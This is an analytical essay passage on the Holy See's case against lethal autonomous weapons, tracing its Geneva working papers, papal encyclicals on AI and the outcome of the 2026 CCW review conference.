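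The Holy See's argument is stronger when it defends the possibility of mercy without predicting how often soldiers will show it. In 2017, its Geneva staff wrote of keeping "a certain space" in war where people can still see the enemy as a brother or sister. A cruel soldier could have acted otherwise, and others can blame him for his cruelty. Mauri points out that once a target meets a machine's conditions for attack, the machine will call off the strike only if one of the facts it takes into account changes.

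### Has the commander already decided?

The United States responds directly to the fourth step in its second paper. It says that when a missile "selects" a target that a person has identified, or that fits a category someone has programmed into it, the weapon carries out what its user intended and no decision passes from human to machine. The paper compares an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters with artillery fire on the same area.

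The answer is convincing for weapons of this kind, because an officer who fires a radar-seeking missile at an air-defence site knows roughly what it will hit and when. The answer is weaker when the weapon stays out longer, covers more ground or looks for people instead of radars, because the officer then knows less about the attacks that will follow.

The American paper gives an example of how a decision to attack can become outdated. If the parties agree to a ceasefire after a commander authorizes an attack but before the weapon strikes, the United States would consider the strike "unintended", even though the target was authorized. Pentagon policy therefore requires these weapons to finish an attack within a time that matches the commander's intentions, or else to stop or get further instructions. The ICRC asks for a similar but stricter condition, a "sufficiently direct and close connection"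 between the user's intent and the consequences of a specific attack.

The Holy See's 2015 paper bases one reason for reserving the decision to kill to human beings on the rule of double effect, a long-standing principle in Catholic ethics. Under this rule, someone may cause a foreseen harm in the course of doing good, but only if they intend the good and not the harm. Applying the rule requires knowing what the person who chose the target or decided to shoot intended. A commander who released a weapon three days earlier may have had no intention about the house it hits.

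A person can also be present at the moment of attack and decide very little. The United States acknowledges that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations exercises "little, if any, judgment". *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) extends this point to AI agents built on language models that combine and interpret intelligence before anyone proposes a strike. If much of the justification for a strike comes from the agents' analysis, human judgement has already been removed from the process by the time an officer approves it. The paper concludes that armies cannot use such agents for this work and still keep the human judgement that nearly everyone says they want.

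This conclusion is relevant to the second American proposal, to let AI sort surveillance video so that analysts could concentrate on tasks requiring judgement. Sorting may already involve judgement if it determines what the analysts see. The conclusion also makes the Holy See's demand harder to satisfy than a rule about who fires. In his 2026 encyclical, Pope Leo XIV asked for human control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible", and an officer who cannot tell why the system recommended a target would struggle to exercise self-aware control.

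### From morality to law

Mauri concedes that no law obliges a human or a machine to spare a lawful target, so an appeal to mercy has moral force at best. A government could accept the whole argument from moral agency and still lawfully deploy an autonomous weapon.

The Holy See uses the Martens Clause to connect its moral argument to law. In this debate, it first alluded to the clause in April 2018 and named it that August, pointing out that the CCW's preamble contains it. According to Catholic Review, the Holy See's mission said in August 2021 that some conduct, "although not explicitly prohibited", remains forbidden by the dictates of morality.

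The Martens Clause began as a diplomatic compromise. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, the large military powers wanted to be able to execute civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, while smaller states wanted to treat them as combatants. The Russian delegate, Martens, proposed wording vague enough for both sides to accept. Lawyers have disagreed ever since about its legal effect. Some see it as an aid to interpreting other rules, while others regard humanity and public conscience as sources of law in their own right. Antonio Cassese, an Italian jurist, took a middle position, arguing that in the law of war a strong shared conviction can create a customary rule even when states have done little in practice to establish it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reasoned similarly in 2000.

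Mauri himself thinks that humanity and public conscience bind states directly only where no treaty or custom applies. People long took for granted that any decision to kill would be made by a human being, so nobody wrote it down. Now that machines could make that decision, he argues, the principle of humanity requires that a person deliberate over each use of lethal force against an individual.

A lack of precedent weakens the argument. Mauri acknowledges that no weapon has ever been banned under the clause alone, and that many states denied that it was binding when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in the 1990s. The legal scholars Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argue that the clause can only fill gaps in the law, and that there are none for autonomous weapons. The United States reads the clause as a reference to the basic principles of the law of war, including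 the protection of civilians. On that reading, it could count in favour of an autonomous weapon that spares more civilians.

The appeal to public conscience also depends on what people think. Balestrero spoke in 2024 of an "ever-growing" public conscience on the matter. The ICRC said in 2018 that polls suggested general opposition, and Human Rights Watch counted 26 states in favour of a ban that July. But some people may oppose the weapons because they expect them to malfunction, and those people could change their minds. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, tries to isolate opposition on principle, for example by asking whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control. It warns that these questions are less suited to measuring opposition that depends on results. To find out whether the public would still object to a weapon that killed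 fewer civilians, researchers would have to vary the weapon's expected performance in the question.

Mauri argues that a treaty is useful even if the clause already forbids autonomous killing, because the Holy See has long wanted unwritten law put in writing for the sake of certainty, and because a clear ban signed by many states is more likely to change what armies do.

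## How does the paper fit the Vatican's wider teaching on AI, and what have states done since?

The 2021 paper's central claim, that only human beings are moral agents, now also appears in an encyclical, one of the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. In November 2026, the states that are party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave its Group of Governmental Experts two more years to write rules on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether those rules will be legally binding.

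### How much authority each document has

The Holy See wrote the 2021 paper for other governments, and Catholics have no religious duty to agree with it.

*Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025, is a note from two Vatican departments ("dicasteries"), one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education. Such a note is addressed mainly to the Church. It explains and applies Church teaching, and ranks below what the pope writes in his own name.

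Papal texts also differ in authority. A speech to politicians or a message for an annual day of peace carries less weight than an encyclical, which JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons* describes as authoritative guidance on how Church doctrine bears on political, social and ethical questions. Encyclicals don't bind governments, but the Church expects Catholics to take them seriously when forming their consciences. A Catholic officer or weapons engineer therefore now has a reason to heed the argument, one that the working paper did not give them.

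### From *Laudato Si'* to *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato Si'* (2015) is about the environment and does not discuss AI. In paragraph 105 he wrote that human responsibility, values and conscience had not kept up with "immense technological development". The Holy See quoted this line to the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2024. The argument is a reason to slow down, which fits a call for a moratorium, but it applies equally to nuclear weapons or genetic engineering and is not specific to machines that make choices.

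The Rome Call for AI Ethics (2020) is a pledge, not Church teaching. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that studies bioethics, signed it with Microsoft, IBM and others. The signatories promised transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Under the pledge, responsibility rests with the people who design and deploy AI, which agrees with the Holy See's view of moral agency. But the pledge does not cover weapons, so a company could sign it and continue to supply an army.

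Francis connected autonomous weapons with the wider subject of AI in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. He wrote that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible subjects, and asked for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". Putzer had used the same three adjectives in Geneva in December 2021, with "supervision" instead of "oversight", so wording from the Holy See's diplomacy had now entered papal teaching. The message also covers subjects such as discrimination, surveillance and work.

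At the G7 summit that June, Francis distinguished a machine's choice from a human decision and asked governments to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. His argument about human control extended beyond war. According to Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, he warned that humanity would have no hope if people lost the power to decide about their own lives and had to depend on the choices of machines.

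*Antiqua et Nova* sets out the view of the mind behind these claims. It objects to treating "intelligence" as one thing that people and computers both have. In computing, it says, a system counts as intelligent if it gives the responses that people associate with intelligence, however it produces them. It describes human intelligence as belonging to a whole person with a body, a history and relationships. The note's section on war applies this to autonomous weapons, which it says lack the "unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making". The Holy See (2025) used the same words at the UN Security Council that September, when it asked for an immediate moratorium and a binding instrument.

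In paragraph 32 of the note, the departments write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". "Currently" suggests that it might one day, whereas the Holy See's delegates speak of a capacity that machines can never have. The departments are firmer in the surrounding paragraphs, where they hold that AI cannot think and remains confined to a logical and mathematical framework. Still, a reader could cite the word "currently" to argue that the objection is temporary.

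Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas* in May 2026. The USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* summarizes the three conditions he sets in paragraph 200. A human being must be accountable through a clear chain of responsibility, lethal force must stay under human control, and the international community must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians. The Holy See had argued for all three in Geneva, and the first two follow directly from its account of moral agency.

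Two paragraphs earlier, Leo had ruled out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He was writing about war, but the phrase covers more than weapons. It would presumably also apply to a hospital program that withdrew life support without a doctor's decision.

Leo also raised a concern that doesn't depend on what any single weapon does. PPC Land's *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war* reports his warning that autonomous weapons make war more "feasible", contrary to the principle that armed force is a last resort in legitimate self-defence. Archbishop Tomasi had predicted something similar in 2014, and Leo made it an objection of principle.

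### Where the Vatican welcomes AI

These documents recognize the value of technology. *Antiqua et Nova* opens by praising scientific work as a way of collaborating with God in perfecting creation. It says that AI can combine data from many fields and help experts with problems that no single discipline can solve, and that it can match or outdo people at some tasks, including medical diagnosis.

Leo has given more attention to medicine than to any other example. In November 2025 he sent a message to a congress on AI and healthcare. Catholic Connect's *Pope Leo XIV Calls for Ethical AI and Human-Centered Healthcare* (2025) reports that he saw unprecedented opportunities in research, healthcare and service, and added that data, however extensive, "must never be confused with intelligence".

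Leo XIV (2026) takes the same position in *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that technology is neither "antagonistic to humanity" nor "inherently evil", but is never neutral, because it takes on the character of those who devise, fund, regulate and use it. In a passage reprinted in The Tablet's *‘The human person risks being reduced to a cog in a machine’*, he says that asking for a slower pace does not mean opposing progress, and that appeals to ethics need the backing of law and independent oversight.

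The Vatican can therefore welcome a program that reads X-rays and oppose one that picks human targets without contradicting itself. The X-ray program is meant to help heal people, and the doctor who reads its report still decides on the treatment. But the argument from moral agency also applies to civilian uses. If a hospital, court or border agency acts automatically on a system's recommendations, the Vatican has much the same objection as it has to the weapon, though fewer lives may be at stake.

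### Pope Leo's appeal of October 2026

Leo made this connection himself on 30 October 2026, about two weeks before the CCW's review conference. Constantin (2026) reports in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* that he was speaking at the Vatican to a meeting organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of AI. He said that some decisions must never pass to machines, and gave the examples of a target list and a border-control database, where a person risks becoming a mere data point.

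Pope Leo urged the states going to Geneva to "take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons", according to Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*. In the encyclical, "disarming" AI means freeing it from any logic that makes it an instrument of domination, exclusion or death, which goes beyond removing it from weapons.

Leo also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personality, arguing that victims would then face "a faceless entity". The Holy See had raised a similar concern about accountability in 2015, when it feared that a commander would blame a software fault. If the software had legal personality, the commander could also blame it in court.

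His wording changed slightly between May and October. In the encyclical he asks for human control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible", while in the speech he asked for oversight that is "effective, informed, and responsible". The difference may come from translation, since the Italian *consapevole* can mean either "self-aware" or "informed". But it matters in practice, because an army can check much more easily whether an operator had certain information than whether he was self-aware.

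### The 2026 paper compared with the 2021 paper

The Holy See's working paper, CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10, is dated 19 November 2026. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists its four parts: an introduction and sections on human dignity, "the imperative of effective and self-aware human agency", and the way forward.

Much of the language comes from Leo's encyclical on AI, which was not available to the delegation in 2021. The Holy See told the conference that machines can only calculate, and that moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of others as persons, which is almost exactly what Leo had written in paragraph 198. The remark that AI makes war faster and more impersonal and reduces victims to data comes from the same paragraph.

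| Subject | 2021 (paper and Putzer's speech) | 2026 (WP.10) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral agency | Weapons cannot truly think, feel, decide or be accountable | Machines can only calculate, which is not moral judgement | Kept |
| Human role | "Adequate, meaningful, and consistent" supervision | "Effective and self-aware" human agency | Sharpened |
| Moratorium | On development and use | On development and use | Kept |
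| Treaty | Negotiate a binding instrument | Negotiate a binding instrument | Kept |
| Outright ban | Putzer named no category | Weapons that target people or can be expected to kill or injure people by accident | New |
| International AI organization | To share technology for peaceful uses | Proposed again, with a role in oversight | Sharpened |

The most important change is the ban. Catholic Culture quotes the Holy See as asking for a "clear and specific prohibition" on LAWS aimed at people and on those that an army can expect to kill or injure people by accident. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), states would observe a moratorium while they negotiate a treaty, which would ban these two groups of weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch was already asking for a ban on weapons that target people in December 2021, before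 the Holy See adopted that demand.

The first half of the ban is fairly clear. It would cover a drone that searches for individual fighters but not a gun that shoots down missiles. Tanks are harder to classify, because a munition that searches for the shape of a tank is aimed at an object but will usually kill the crew, and not by accident. Unless states settle whether a crewed vehicle counts as a human target, they will disagree about whether the ban covers a large class of weapons.

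The second half is stricter than existing law, whose proportionality rule lets a commander go ahead with some attacks that he expects to harm civilians. Read literally, the Holy See's wording would prohibit an autonomous weapon whenever its users could expect any accidental casualties. It would rule out using one to bomb a bridge even if a piloted aircraft could lawfully do so at greater risk to a passer-by. The Holy See can defend this difference by its belief that only a person can weigh one life against a military purpose, but a government that cares mainly about the number of casualties will find it perverse.

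The section title on "self-aware human agency" also shifts the emphasis from supervision of the system to the person operating it. An inspector can check supervision from outside by looking for a radio link and an abort button. To test for agency, an army would have to ask whether the operator understood that he was deciding to kill someone, and whether he had the time and knowledge to decide otherwise. This is closer to what the Holy See has always cared about, and it helps close the gap that "supervision" left open in 2021. But agency is harder to write into a treaty, so states would probably have to rely on substitutes, such as limits on how many attacks one operator may approve in an hour.

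According to InfoVaticana, the Holy See also argued that distinction and proportionality require "unique and irreplaceable" human virtues. This turns the moral argument into a legal one, because if applying those rules takes virtues that machines lack, a weapon that applies them by itself violates existing law. The United States would reply, as it did in 2018, that the commander has already made the decision.

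In the new paper, the Holy See warns that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off an escalation that nobody could control. This could happen even if each weapon worked exactly as intended and each commander had judged his own attack carefully. The argument does not depend on a theory of moral agency, so it may appeal to governments that reject the paper's other arguments.

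In one respect the paper is more cautious than the encyclical. CCJR (2026) reprints the passage in which Leo calls the theory of just war "outdated" but preserves a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". InfoVaticana notes that the working paper stays out of that dispute and does not question the lawfulness of armed defence. That was sensible in Geneva, where the Holy See was asking armies to accept limits on how they fight, because IHL applies to both sides regardless of whose cause is just.

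### What the experts and the conference did

Since 2021, the GGE had been turning its discussions into a draft text. The 2024 and 2025 drafts combined prohibitions with regulation. States would not use weapons that cannot comply with IHL, and would limit the others, for instance by restricting what they target, where they operate and for how long. The drafts referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which allows different arrangements at sea and in a city.

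In November 2025 Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a joint paper on the group's work on behalf of 44 parties, including France and Germany. The experts adopted their final report on 3 September 2026. By that month support had grown, and more than 70 states had backed the text as a basis for negotiation.

Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the review conference, released a slower version of the plan, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks. Six days later 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

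The seventh review conference opened on 16 November. By its midpoint 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. Delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words and finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

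The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). This keeps Schialer's end date but drops his mandate to negotiate a protocol. Because the expert group works by consensus, a state that blocked a treaty in November can block a recommendation for one later.

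The chair, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wants new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse". There has been some progress since 2021, because the experts now have a text and a date. The Holy See did not get the moratorium or the treaty negotiations it had asked for.

### Why states disagree about a treaty

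Part of the case for a treaty is that the weapons' capabilities are advancing faster than the legal restraints on them. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Mirjana Spoljaric, said that this gap had widened. They also warned, on moral grounds, that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously. *The machines must not choose who dies* (ICRC, 2026) cites Guterres as reporting that many states consider it simply unethical to leave the decision to take a life to a machine.

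Opponents mostly argue that they do not need new law. The United States has held since 2018 that IHL already governs these weapons and that autonomy can spare civilians, and Russia regards existing law as sufficient. A state that kept to a ban also could not easily tell whether its rival was doing the same, because a drone that needs a person's approval today may not need it after a software update. This problem is serious but not decisive, since armies have largely done without blinding lasers even though the CCW's protocol on them has no inspectors.

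Supporters could also leave the CCW and write a treaty among themselves, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. Without the consensus rule, they could probably adopt stronger terms, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might never join, as the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty. The Holy See has reason to be impatient with consensus. In February 2026 its delegate told the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, that a long stalemate had deprived that body of its reason to exist, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

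### Did the Holy See's papers shape the text?

The Holy See tried to influence the draft, but there is little evidence that it succeeded. In an August 2024 statement, reproduced in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban* (2024), Balestrero asked the experts to keep references to human dignity. But the Red Cross and many governments also wanted ethics in the text, so even if the references survived, nobody could credit them to the Holy See alone.

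The timing makes it less likely that the two conference papers influenced the experts. The 2021 paper came after the GGE had finished for the year, and the 2026 paper is dated one day before the conference was due to end. The experts' phrase "judgement and control" was also common among delegations well before 2021. The Holy See's terms, "consistent" supervision and "self-aware" agency, do not appear in the 2024 and 2025 drafts.

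The Holy See may have influenced the public debate more than the drafting of the agreement. Reuters listed the pope with the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross among those calling for strong and binding rules, but did not attribute any part of the agreement to him.
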